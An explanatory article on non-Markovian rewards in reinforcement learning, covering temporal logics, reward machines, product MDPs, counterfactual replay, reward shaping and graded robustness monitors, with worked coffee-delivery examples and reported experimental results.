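# Non-Markovian rewards in reinforcement learning: temporal-logic and history-dependent objectives, and how far they generalise

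## Markov rewards, trajectories and temporal logic

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The reward at each moment usually depends only on what happens at that moment. A non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier events. For example, a delivery robot might earn a point for entering the office only if it has already picked up the coffee. Researchers usually write such rewards in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, or as small finite-state machines.

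Some of them go further and claim that a task written in logic keeps its meaning when the environment changes, while a numerical reward may need retuning. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare this to programming. The environment is the input, the reward function is the program and the resulting behaviour is the output, and ideally the same program would work on every input. Whether logic achieves this, and whether numerical rewards fail to, depends a good deal on what "work" means, and clarifying that requires some definitions.

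### The standard model

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P, where P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a robot in an office building laid out as a grid, the state is the cell it stands on and the actions are the four compass moves. On a wet patch, the action "north" might move the robot north with probability 0.9 and east with probability 0.1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions.

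The agent normally knows the states and actions but not P. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a simulator, which may be the physical robot. The agent can reset it to the start, or take an action and observe the next state. It learns about P only from these samples.

A Markov reward is a function r(s, a, s′) that gives a number to the current transition and ignores everything before it. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

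r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. Discounting keeps infinite sums finite (a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10), but it also builds impatience into the objective. The main alternative is the limit-average reward, the long-run mean reward per step, under which no finite delay costs anything.

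Markov rewards are popular because they make values recursive. If the reward depends only on the current transition, the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming relies on this recursion, as does Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. Without the Markov assumption, a state no longer has a single value, because its value depends on how the agent got there.

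### Rewards that need a memory

The office grid and its task, fetching coffee and then going to the office, come from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). Two trajectories can end with the same step, from the corridor cell through the office door, even though the robot passed the coffee machine earlier in one and went straight to the office in the other. The first should earn a reward of 1 and the second 0. But the last step has the same s, a and s′ in both, so any function r(s, a, s′) must give it the same reward.

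The designer should have included "carrying coffee" in the state, and this is more or less what everyone ends up doing. Whether a task's reward is Markovian therefore depends on which states the designer uses to describe the world.

Tasks whose rewards depend on history are common. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi give the example of always closing a door after opening it. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, use a map modelled on the video game Minecraft, where the agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then reach a door, and avoid lava throughout. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, wanted to reward a robot for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. They also noticed that even "reach the goal" can mean several different rewards when rewards can depend on history. If the agent is rewarded at every step it spends at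 the goal, it has a reason to stay there. If it is rewarded only on first arrival, it doesn't. If it is rewarded at most once every k steps, it has a reason to be at the goal again after k steps.

The most general objective of this kind is a trajectory utility, a function f that gives each whole trajectory one number. The policy is chosen to maximise the expected value of f. The discounted return is one example, and another is a function that gives 1 if the coffee reached the office and 0 otherwise. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to state an objective, including arbitrary trajectory utilities. It describes abstract objectives of this sort as capturing intuitive goals but being generally intractable to optimise.

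Treating the entire history so far as the state always restores the Markov property, so any reward that depends on the past becomes a function of the current state. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially. A robot with four moves, each with a predictable result, has 4²⁰ possible histories after twenty steps, about 1.1 trillion, and each further step multiplies that by four. The agent also never revisits a state within a single run, because its history keeps growing. This makes learning difficult, since tabular Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note.

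Most of that history is irrelevant. For the coffee task the agent only needs to remember whether it has been to the coffee machine, which at most doubles the number of states. The method of Bacchus and colleagues is built around an algorithm that works out which facts about the past a reward depends on and adds only those to the state. Their worked example has two yes-or-no facts, hence four states, and gives a reward when one fact holds now and the other held two steps ago. With the relevant history added, twelve states are enough. Some rewards need a lot of memory under any method. To reward a fact that held exactly n steps ago, the agent must remember whether it held at each of the last n steps, which makes 2ⁿ cases. Reward machines and other automata are a tidier way to store such memory, and the environment combined with the automaton is again an ordinary MDP.

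### Linear temporal logic

Attaching only the relevant past requires a way to specify which past is relevant, and temporal logic provides one. It starts from propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "at the coffee machine" or "at the office", and a labelling function L, which maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. (Some writers, including Toro Icarte and colleagues, label transitions instead of states, but the difference matters little here.) A trajectory then yields a sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and temporal-logic formulas are evaluated only on that sequence.

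Much of the appeal for portability comes from this labelling step, which precedes any logic. A reward table over grid cells is useless in a building with a different floor plan, but a task stated in terms of "coffee" and "office" carries over to any building for which someone can supply a labelling function. Alur and colleagues call specifications of this kind abstract for that reason. Someone must still build L for each building, and Umili and colleagues point out that the large majority of research in the area assumes the agent observes the propositions perfectly.

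Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, combines propositions with "and", "or" and "not" and with operators that refer to later steps. These four do nearly all the work:

| Operator | True at a given step if | A task |
|---|---|---|
| Next, X φ | φ holds at the following step | After ringing the bell, step back at once: G(bell → X back) |
| Eventually, F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | Get the car to the top of the hill: F top |
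| Always, G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | Never drop the pole: G ¬dropped |
| Until, φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | Avoid the bad square on the way to the goal: ¬bad U goal |

The car, the pole and the bad square are standard test problems in reinforcement learning, and the translations come from Littman and colleagues. A formula is true of a trajectory if it is true at the first step.

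Operators can be nested, and most interesting tasks need nesting. "Fetch the coffee, then go to the office" becomes F(coffee ∧ F office), which means that at some point the robot is at the coffee machine, and at that moment or later it is in the office. The formula still holds if the robot also passes through the office beforehand. If the robot must also avoid stepping on decorations and breaking them, the task becomes ¬broken U (coffee ∧ (¬broken U office)). The order of the operators also matters. G F p means that p recurs forever, as when a patrol keeps returning to the gate, whereas F G p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true, as in balancing a pendulum upright.

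Standard LTL describes infinite sequences. A variant called LTLf has the same syntax but describes finite sequences, which suits tasks that end. On a finite trajectory, "always" covers only the steps from the current one to the last, and G F p and F G p both mean that p holds at the last step. Bacchus and colleagues chose a logic whose operators refer to the past ("once", "since", "previously"), reasoning that an agent should be rewarded for what has already happened.

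A formula φ is either true or false of a trajectory, so it defines a trajectory utility that is 1 when φ is true and 0 when it is false. The expected utility under a policy π is the satisfaction probability, the chance that π produces a trajectory that satisfies φ. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) write this as Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1[τ ⊨ φ]], where τ is the trajectory and 1[τ ⊨ φ] is its utility. An optimal policy maximises this probability.

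Maximising the satisfaction probability can lead to different behaviour from maximising a discounted reward. Suppose that the robot can deliver the coffee by a short route of 4 steps, with a 5% chance of breaking a decoration, or by a detour of 12 steps, with a 1% chance. The detour has the higher satisfaction probability, 0.99 against 0.95. But if safe delivery gives a reward of 1, discounted with γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 0.95 × 0.9⁴, about 0.62, for the short route and 0.99 × 0.9¹², about 0.28, for the detour. The detour has the higher expected discounted reward only if γ is above roughly 0.995. The disagreement comes from the discounting, not from memory, since both objectives depend on whether the coffee has been delivered and whether a decoration has been broken.

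### What "invariant to transition probabilities" can mean

When applied to logical specifications, "environment-independent" can refer to any of three properties, and switching between them within an argument leads to errors.

One is invariance of *meaning*, which holds when the specification evaluates a given trajectory the same way under every P. LTL has this property because P is not an input to the formula. If the robot fetched the coffee and then reached the office at step nine, F(coffee ∧ F office) is true of that trajectory whether the floor was dry or wet. P affects how likely the trajectory is, and therefore the probability of satisfying the formula.

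A Markov reward has this kind of invariance too. The function r(s, a, s′) returns the same number for the same transition whatever P is, and the discounted return of a given trajectory is equally fixed. The absence of probabilities from formulas therefore does not settle the matter, since reward functions need not mention them either. The dispute is about whether maximising the fixed reward in a new environment still yields the behaviour that the designer wanted. Littman and colleagues say that it often does not, and construct a small environment in which, after a modest rise in the chance of slipping, no penalty for bad states produces that behaviour.

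That complaint belongs to a different question about the reward, namely whether one reward function induces the right policy under every P. Alur and colleagues make this question precise by defining an optimality-preserving translation. It takes the states, the actions, the starting state, the labelling function and the specification, but not P, and returns a reward-based objective such that, for all P, every policy optimal for the reward is also optimal for the specification. For each P taken separately, there may well be a reward that works, but the definition is demanding because it requires a single reward, chosen without knowing P, that works for all of them.

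Researchers with no interest in logic use nearly the same test. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) infer a Markov reward from expert demonstrations so that it can be reused in new environments where the original policy would fail. They call a learned reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition function P in some set. Supporters of Markov rewards and supporters of temporal logic therefore both care about changing environments.

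Learned rewards can fail this test badly. Suppose an action leads to the left room or the right room with equal chance. A reward of 1 in either room has the same expected value as a reward of 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so the two favour the same behaviour as long as P is unchanged. If P changes so that the action leads to the left room only one time in ten, the expected value of the first reward is still 1, but that of the second falls to 0.2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) contains a general theorem to this effect. If a learning method cannot distinguish such rewards, then wherever P has changed, the expected reward it has learned for an action could take any value. This can happen even though the learned function itself is unchanged, so invariance of meaning offers little reassurance.

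Another question is whether an optimal or near-optimal *policy* stays near-optimal when P shifts. It may not, even if the specification is clear. Littman and colleagues consider the task "stay in the good state forever" with two actions, each of which keeps the agent there with some probability per step. If that probability is exactly 1, the agent is certain to succeed. If it is 0.9999, the agent eventually leaves the state, so its probability of satisfying the specification is 0. An agent whose estimate of P is off in the fourth decimal place may therefore pick the worst action available, even though the formula's meaning hasn't changed. With discounted rewards, by contrast, an optimal policy for a sufficiently accurate model is near-optimal in the real environment.

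### The evidence available

Three kinds of evidence bear on these questions. One is constructed examples, like those by Littman and colleagues, which have only a few states, so anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. A single example is enough to refute a universal claim ("a fixed reward always suffices"), but it doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. Littman and colleagues say they have also observed the problem in large and natural state spaces.

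Proofs cover all environments at once, so their conclusions depend heavily on their definitions. Subramani and colleagues count an objective as expressible only if a formalism reproduces its ranking of *all* policies, and they consider only policies that depend on the current state alone. Alur and colleagues care only about which policies are optimal, and they allow policies that depend on the whole history. A task can therefore be impossible to express under one definition and easy to express under the other without the theorems contradicting each other.

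Experiments are the only evidence of what trained agents do, and nearly all are run in simulation. The April 2026 benchmark by Guo and colleagues is among the broadest. It has 19 variants of simulated navigation and robot-arm environments, with several robot bodies and target regions that move in some variants, but the arm only reaches for and avoids coloured regions and never grasps anything. Guo and colleagues built it partly because earlier studies often tested a method in a single environment or a narrow range of similar ones, which shows little about whether results hold in other environments.

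## Reward machines and how they restore the Markov property

A non-Markovian reward decision process is an MDP except that its reward function takes the whole history so far as input. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to convert such processes into ordinary MDPs by deriving the memory a task needs from its description and adding it to the environment's state.

### From reward formulas to automata

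Bacchus and colleagues describe the reward as a list of formulas in past-time logic, each with a number attached. At every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far. The coffee task needs only one formula, which is true when the robot is in the office now, has been at the coffee machine, and has never stood on a decoration.

The memory comes from splitting each formula into a condition on the present and a condition on the previous step. "Once at the coffee machine" is true now if the robot is there now or if the formula was true one step ago, so one stored bit and the current cell are enough to update it. The method splits formulas using an operation called regression, which takes a formula and the current state and returns what must have held one step earlier. In the office, the coffee formula regresses to "once at the coffee machine and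 never on a decoration". In the corridor, it regresses to "false", because the formula requires the robot to be in the office now, whatever happened before.

The algorithm uses regression to collect the formulas that might matter in each state. It then explores forward from the start and labels every state it reaches with the truth values of those formulas. The coffee task has two facts to track, which give four combinations. After the robot has broken a decoration, the coffee no longer matters, so a final minimisation step can reduce the four to three. The algorithm requires the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities.

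Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, take the same approach with temporal logics whose operators refer to the future. They translate each reward formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a start state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the incoming label. Some states are accepting, and the automaton is in one of them exactly when the trajectory so far satisfies the formula.

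They also use a richer logic than LTLf, called LDLf (linear dynamic logic on finite traces), which adds regular expressions, the patterns of sequence, choice and repetition used in text search. In one of their examples, a physician should check a patient (a) and then update the record (b), repeat this any number of times, and upload the records (c) at the end of each round. The regular expression for this is ((a; b)*; c)*, where the star means "any number of times". The same task takes five clauses in LTLf. LTLf cannot express some tasks that a two-state automaton can check, such as "the robot has passed the gate an even number of times".

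Automata also make rewards easy to combine. To add a reward formula, a designer builds one more automaton and runs it alongside the others. Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, the combination is too, provided the designer keeps the rewards for different formulas separate.

By default, the agent in this scheme receives the reward at every step at which the trajectory *so far* satisfies the formula. For F(coffee ∧ F office), it receives the reward at the delivery and at every step afterwards. To reward the finished trajectory once, Brafman and colleagues add a "stop" action and make every reward conditional on having stopped. With a single formula whose reward is 1 and no discounting, the expected reward is then the probability of satisfying the formula.

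### How large the automaton gets

In the worst case, the automaton for an LTLf or LDLf formula is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The first exponential comes from recording obligations, which are conditions that the rest of the trajectory still has to meet. Any subset of a formula's n parts can be outstanding, so there are up to about 2ⁿ cases. The second comes from ambiguity about which obligations apply. When the robot reaches the coffee machine, either this visit or a later one might be the one that counts, and a deterministic automaton has to track every such possibility at once. It may therefore need a state for each *set* of cases, which is up to about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, or about 4.3 billion when n = 5.

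Past-time logic avoids the second exponential. A formula about the past is already true or false, so one bit per subformula is enough. Bacchus and colleagues get a bound of 2ᴸ labels per environment state, where L is the total length of the reward formulas, or 32 for L = 5. Their algorithm does not always reach the smallest result directly. A variant does, but it can take exponentially many iterations, so they suggest trying the variant first and using the simpler method for any formula that causes trouble.

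The gap between the bounds is a weaker argument for past-time logic than it seems. LTLf and past-time logic can express the same tasks, so if the smallest automaton for an LTLf formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length, any past-time formula for the same task must be exponentially longer than the LTLf one.

Brafman and colleagues say that the automaton is usually manageable despite the worst case, but they give the claim only one sentence, based on a 2005 experimental study of automata constructions. The tasks in reinforcement-learning papers are a weak test of the claim because their automata have only a handful of states. Growth in these tasks comes mainly from subtasks that the agent may do in any order. For example, an agent that must collect k objects in any order has to remember which ones it already has, which gives 2ᵏ possible combinations, or 1,024 for ten objects. An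 implementation can avoid building the whole automaton by computing each next state only when the agent's trajectory leads there. This saves work when most of the states are unreachable, though the resulting states may include duplicates that minimisation would have merged.

### A reward machine for the coffee task

In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) write the reward function as a finite-state machine and give the machine to the agent. A learning agent usually treats its reward function as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. They argue that it is reasonable to assume the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities P, but that somebody programmed the reward function, so there is little reason to hide the program from the agent.

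In the cleaner definition from their 2020 paper, a reward machine over a set of propositions is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode. It may be empty, for tasks that never end.
- δᵤ is the transition rule. It takes the current machine state and the set of propositions true at this step, and gives the next machine state.
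- δᵣ gives, for each machine state, a Markov reward function r(s, a, s′) that applies while the machine is in that state.

In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ takes the machine state and the current propositions and returns a number. That is enough for "get coffee, take it to the office, never step on the decorations". The machine has two ordinary states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (coffee collected), and the terminal states can be named "done" and "broken":

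| Machine state | What is true at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | broken | 0 |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | done | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | broken | 0 |

Suppose now that the robot starts in a corridor cell with the coffee machine on one side, a storeroom on the other and the office ahead. Here are two trajectories of three steps:

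| Step | Trajectory A | Machine state and reward | Trajectory B | Machine state and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | corridor | u₀ | corridor | u₀ |
| 1 | coffee machine | u₁, 0 | storeroom | u₀, 0 |
| 2 | corridor | u₁, 0 | corridor | u₀, 0 |
| 3 | office | done, 1 | office | u₀, 0 |

Both trajectories end with the same move from the corridor into the office, but only A earns the reward. The episode continues after B, so the robot can still go back for the coffee.

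The limits of the formalism follow from its finite memory. A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, a machine can give different rewards for different histories as long as finitely many regular expressions tell those histories apart. It can't count without limit, so no reward machine pays according to how many times in total the robot has visited a cell. (Extensions with clocks or counters exist.)

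Toro Icarte and colleagues also argue that reward machines improve on temporal logic because they can reward different behaviours by different amounts. This is an advantage over methods that reward only the completion of a formula, but Bacchus and colleagues could already do something similar. They give larger rewards for faster responses to a request by attaching separate rewards to responding within one, two and three steps. The larger novelty of reward machines is that the learning algorithm can use their structure.

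### The product MDP

The rewards in the coffee task become Markovian when the state is the pair (s, u) of cell and machine state. In trajectory A the last transition is from (corridor, u₁) to (office, done), and in B it is from (corridor, u₀) to (office, u₀). These are different transitions, so an ordinary reward function can give them different rewards.

The environment combined with the machine in this way is the product MDP. Its transition probabilities are

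P′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = P(s, a, s′) if u′ is the machine state that δᵤ gives, and 0 otherwise.

The 2018 version of the coffee machine has four states, because it represents "done" and "broken" by ordinary states that the machine never leaves instead of terminal ones. On a grid of 100 cells, the product therefore has 400 states. The machine gives no further reward once it is in "done" or "broken", so a designer could merge the two and reduce the product to 300 states. The version above has two ordinary states, so the agent has a decision to make in 200 pairs of cell and machine state, and the remaining pairs are terminal. With four moves, a learner has to estimate 800 values, compared with 400 for the grid alone.

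A policy that is optimal in the product is also optimal for the original history-dependent reward. Because the machine is deterministic, each trajectory in the environment from a given starting cell corresponds to exactly one trajectory in the product. The two trajectories have the same probability under the same actions and earn the same rewards. So a product policy, which depends only on (s, u), has the same expected return when the robot follows it in the office and updates u as it goes.

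A policy that uses the entire history cannot do better than the best policy that looks only at the current state of the product. Any history-dependent policy can also be run in the product, where it has the same return. The product is an MDP, and in an MDP with discounted rewards, remembering earlier states cannot improve on the best return. Bacchus and colleagues proved the result for their expanded states, and it carries over to automata and reward machines.

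None of this depends on the values in P. The designer writes the machine and the labelling function without knowing them, and can use the same machine in a dry office or a wet one. For each floor, the product faithfully represents the history-dependent problem. This makes the representation of the reward portable, but not the choice of objective. The machine still outputs numerical rewards that the agent discounts, so with γ = 0.9 the agent still prefers the short, riskier delivery route to the safer detour.

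### Learning with the machine in view

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can run on the product without modification. With tabular Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted return from taking action a in the pair (s, u). One step of learning goes like this:

1. The agent looks at its cell s and the machine state u. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one.
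2. The environment moves it to s′, and the labelling function reports which propositions are true.
3. The machine gives a reward r and a next state u′.
4. The agent moves q(s, u, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. If the episode has ended, it uses r alone.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first time the robot carries coffee from the corridor into the office, its estimate for that move rises to 0.5. The next time it steps into that corridor cell with coffee, its estimate for the move into that cell rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Value thus spreads backwards one step per visit. But before the first delivery, every reward is 0, so there is no value to spread. This is the problem of sparse rewards, and it gets worse as tasks get longer, because a robot moving more or less at random must complete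 the whole sequence before it learns anything about any part of it.

Access to the machine allows the agent to learn more from each step. In the last step of trajectory B, the robot enters the office without coffee. Plain Q-learning makes one update from this step, for u₀, with a reward of 0. An agent with the machine's transition table can also look up that the same move in u₁ would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. It adds this as a second, synthetic experience, which raises its estimate for entering the office *with* coffee to 0.5, even though it has never picked up a cup. When it does find the coffee, it already has an estimate for the final step of the route.

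Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real transition (s, a, s′), the agent replays it from every machine state ū in U, with the reward and next machine state that the table gives for ū. Adding this to Q-learning takes two lines of code. CRM works only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions chosen by another policy, because the agent's choice of action did not depend on ū. Tabular Q-learning with CRM provably converges to an optimal policy under the same condition as without it. The original 2018 algorithm, QRM, does the same with a separate table of values for each machine state. It also replays each step for other tasks, so an agent learning three office tasks with machines of 4, 4 and 5 states updates 13 tables after every move.

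The replay is valid because the machine state does not affect how the robot moves. If a full cup made the robot slip more often, samples gathered without coffee would give the wrong transition probabilities for u₁, and the designer would have to include "carrying coffee" in s.

Non-Markovian *dynamics* are a separate problem from non-Markovian rewards. With such dynamics, the probability of each next state depends on earlier events, as when a motor becomes less reliable with every step since its last service. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* considers processes in which both the dynamics and the rewards may depend on history. Later work uses the term "regular decision process" when finitely many regular expressions capture the relevant history. The mathematical remedy is the same as for rewards, an automaton that tracks the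 relevant past. In practice, non-Markovian dynamics are harder for a learner because the agent normally has to discover which past events affect the environment, whereas a designer can write down what a task requires the agent to remember.

The hierarchical variant, HRM, also uses the reward machine to split the task into subtasks. It learns one policy for each edge of the machine ("get the coffee", "reach the office") and a high-level policy that chooses among them. HRM learns quickly, but it can converge to a suboptimal solution. For example, the office map has two coffee machines, and the "get the coffee" policy always goes to the nearer one, even when going to the other would make the whole trip shorter.

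### Shaping rewards over machine states

The other remedy for sparse rewards is to add intermediate ones. Doing this carelessly changes the task, because a robot that earns a bonus whenever it picks up coffee may just keep picking up coffee. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state x a potential Φ(x), which must be 0 for terminal states, and adds γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward for moving from x to x′. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

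Potentials can be computed automatically from a reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any event happen, and compute the value of each machine state. Each state's potential is the negative of its value. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, u₀ has the value 0.9 and u₁ the value 1. Each step therefore earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 while the machine stays in u₀, and slightly more, 0.1, while it stays in u₁, where the robot has the coffee.

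With these values, a robot that steps on a decoration from u₀ immediately receives a reward of 0.9. A robot that wanders forever without coffee receives 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting. Delivering the coffee is still the best policy, because only delivery adds anything to this shared baseline. The designer can't remove the reward for breaking a decoration by giving "broken" a worse potential than "done", because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

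The cancellation doesn't involve P, so shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities. Such a change to a numerical reward is therefore safe to carry from one environment to another. The equivalence in the example of the left and right rooms was much weaker, because the two rewards were interchangeable only until the odds changed.

Experiments on whether shaping speeds up learning have had mixed results. In grid environments, it helped Q-learning and CRM but mostly made HRM worse, and Toro Icarte and colleagues say they are not certain why. When they trained neural networks on ten tasks in an environment with continuous states, shaping reduced the performance of every method.

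### Measured savings, and their cost

The two reward-machine papers report sample savings mainly as learning curves, so there is no single factor to quote. In the 2018 experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent trained on four office tasks for 50,000 steps. QRM found optimal policies for all four well before the end, while Q-learning on the product had not found them by then. QRM also outperformed Q-learning on the product in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks and in "water world", where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order.

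That paper scores agents by discounted reward relative to the best possible, which makes small inefficiencies look large. If the best policy finishes in 100 steps and another takes 104, the slower one scores 0.66 with γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8. The 2020 paper uses average reward per step instead, which gives the slower policy 0.96. So the 2018 curves probably exaggerate how far the hierarchical methods fell short. CRM, which replays experience, still outperformed Q-learning on the product in both grids under the new measure, though by less when the agent had only one office task to learn. In the Minecraft-like grid, where rewards are sparser, Toro Icarte and colleagues call Q-learning alone "hopeless".

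The largest differences came from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints and a continuous range of forces for each. In one task, it earned a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points, within a limit of 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM averaged 9 laps and HRM about 6, because HRM ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while CRM learned to brake. In another task, the runner had to pass four markers and reach a fifth. HRM did best there, finishing in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. Replay helps when the agent happens to complete one part of a task while attempting another. Here, the runner can't reach the last marker without passing the others, so the machine is already in its last state whenever the runner gets there, and the replays add no new successes.

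All of these experiments measure how fast an agent learns. The grids and ball layouts vary from run to run, but each agent is scored on the layout it trained on, so the results don't show that a learned policy still works when the transition probabilities P change. A designer could reuse the coffee task's reward machine in a wetter building without changing its table, but the robot would have to relearn its values because they are averages over the old building's transitions.

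The saving in samples also costs computation, because the agent makes one update per machine state instead of one per step. With several tasks it makes one for every state of every task's machine. Average running times from the 2020 paper were:

| Environment | Tasks | Q-learning on the product | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 1 | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Office grid | 4 | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds |
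| Minecraft-like grid | 1 | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid | 10 | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes |
| Water world (neural networks) | 1 | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Water world (neural networks) | 10 | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours |

The extra computation is usually worthwhile for a physical robot, because real steps take longer than the computation does. It may not be in a fast simulator, where an agent without replay could use the extra time to collect more samples. But more samples did not help on the lap task, where Toro Icarte and colleagues ran the standard algorithm on the product for 30 million steps over three days and it never did better than a random policy.

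## Objectives with deadlines, degrees of success and counting

A reward machine takes yes-or-no events as input and tracks which of finitely many stages a task has reached. Many ordinary requirements don't fit that format. "Deliver the coffee within ten minutes" needs a clock, and "keep well clear of the walls" is a matter of degree. "Fetch box H123 if it weighs under 10 kilos" involves data that someone must first turn into propositions. "Return as many cups as you took" needs a count with no upper limit. Researchers have extended reward machines to handle each of these cases. None of these extensions requires the transition probabilities P, but each has a drawback, usually a larger state or weaker guarantees.

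### Degrees of success

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with inequalities over measured quantities, such as "the distance to the wall is more than 0.5 metres". It also attaches time intervals to the operators, so F[0,10] p means that p holds at some point in the next 10 time units. Besides being true or false of a trajectory, a formula has a robustness value ρ, which measures the margin by which the trajectory satisfies or violates it:

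- For an inequality f(s) > c, ρ is the margin f(s) − c.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the steps it covers, and "eventually" the maximum.

A positive ρ means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative ρ that it doesn't. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, use a close relative of STL without the time intervals. Their example is the formula "eventually s is between 5 and 10", on a trajectory with the readings 11, 6 and 7:

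| Reading s | s − 5 | 10 − s | Minimum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

"Eventually" takes the maximum of the last column, so ρ = 2. "Always" would take the minimum, −1, so the formula would be false.

Failed trajectories now get different scores, so the agent can improve before its first success. For example, a trajectory that gets no closer than 10.5 has ρ = −0.5, which is better than −1. But minima and maxima depend on the value at a single moment, and changing the 6 to 6.5 leaves ρ at 2. They also have sharp corners, which make it harder to use gradient-based methods. Li and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation, which introduces some error. With its smoothing parameter β set to 1, the approximate maximum of −1, 1 and 2 is about 2.35.

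### Graded reward monitors

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) applies the same idea to LTLf. Every proposition gets a value between 0 and 1, "not" turns v into 1 − v, and the other operators again take minima and maxima. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, for instance, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the angle reaches 0.209 radians.

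Their monitor stores running values in registers. For "eventually at the office", one register holds the highest value of "at the office" so far, and at every step the monitor gives a reward equal to that value times a fixed weight. Once the agent violates a formula that only forbids things, the monitor gives zero reward or a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode and blocks the rewards from all other formulas.

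The number of machine states and transitions grows only linearly with the length of the formula, whereas the size of an ordinary LTLf automaton can grow doubly exponentially. However, the machine state advances in the same way whatever the agent does, so the registers hold all the memory. Adalat and Belardinelli define the product state as the environment's state plus the machine state, without the registers. Two histories can therefore reach the same product state with different register values and earn different rewards for the same next step. For the reward to be Markovian in general, the agent would have to observe the registers too, and with real-valued registers the state space is no longer finite.

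They compared graded monitors with yes-or-no monitors, and with the environments' original hand-written rewards, in 12 simulated environments. The score is average task completion over training, which the agent never sees. These are half of the environments:

| Environment | Yes-or-no monitor | Graded monitor | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | 4.8% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
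| Pendulum | 45.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Mountain Car | 37.0% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Taxi | 46.5% | 52.8% | 71.2% |
| Island Navigation | 76.4% | 76.7% | 96.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 62.2% | 59.0% | 58.9% |

The graded monitor scored higher than the yes-or-no one in 11 of the 12 cases, but Acrobot was an outlier and the median gain was only about 2.3 percentage points. The hand-written reward did better than the graded monitor in 9 of the 12. The Frozen Lake result contradicts Adalat and Belardinelli's expectation that a graded monitor will do at least as well as a yes-or-no one. They point out, however, that distance is a poor guide in small grids because it ignores obstacles. A robot can be one cell from the goal but on the wrong side of a wall.

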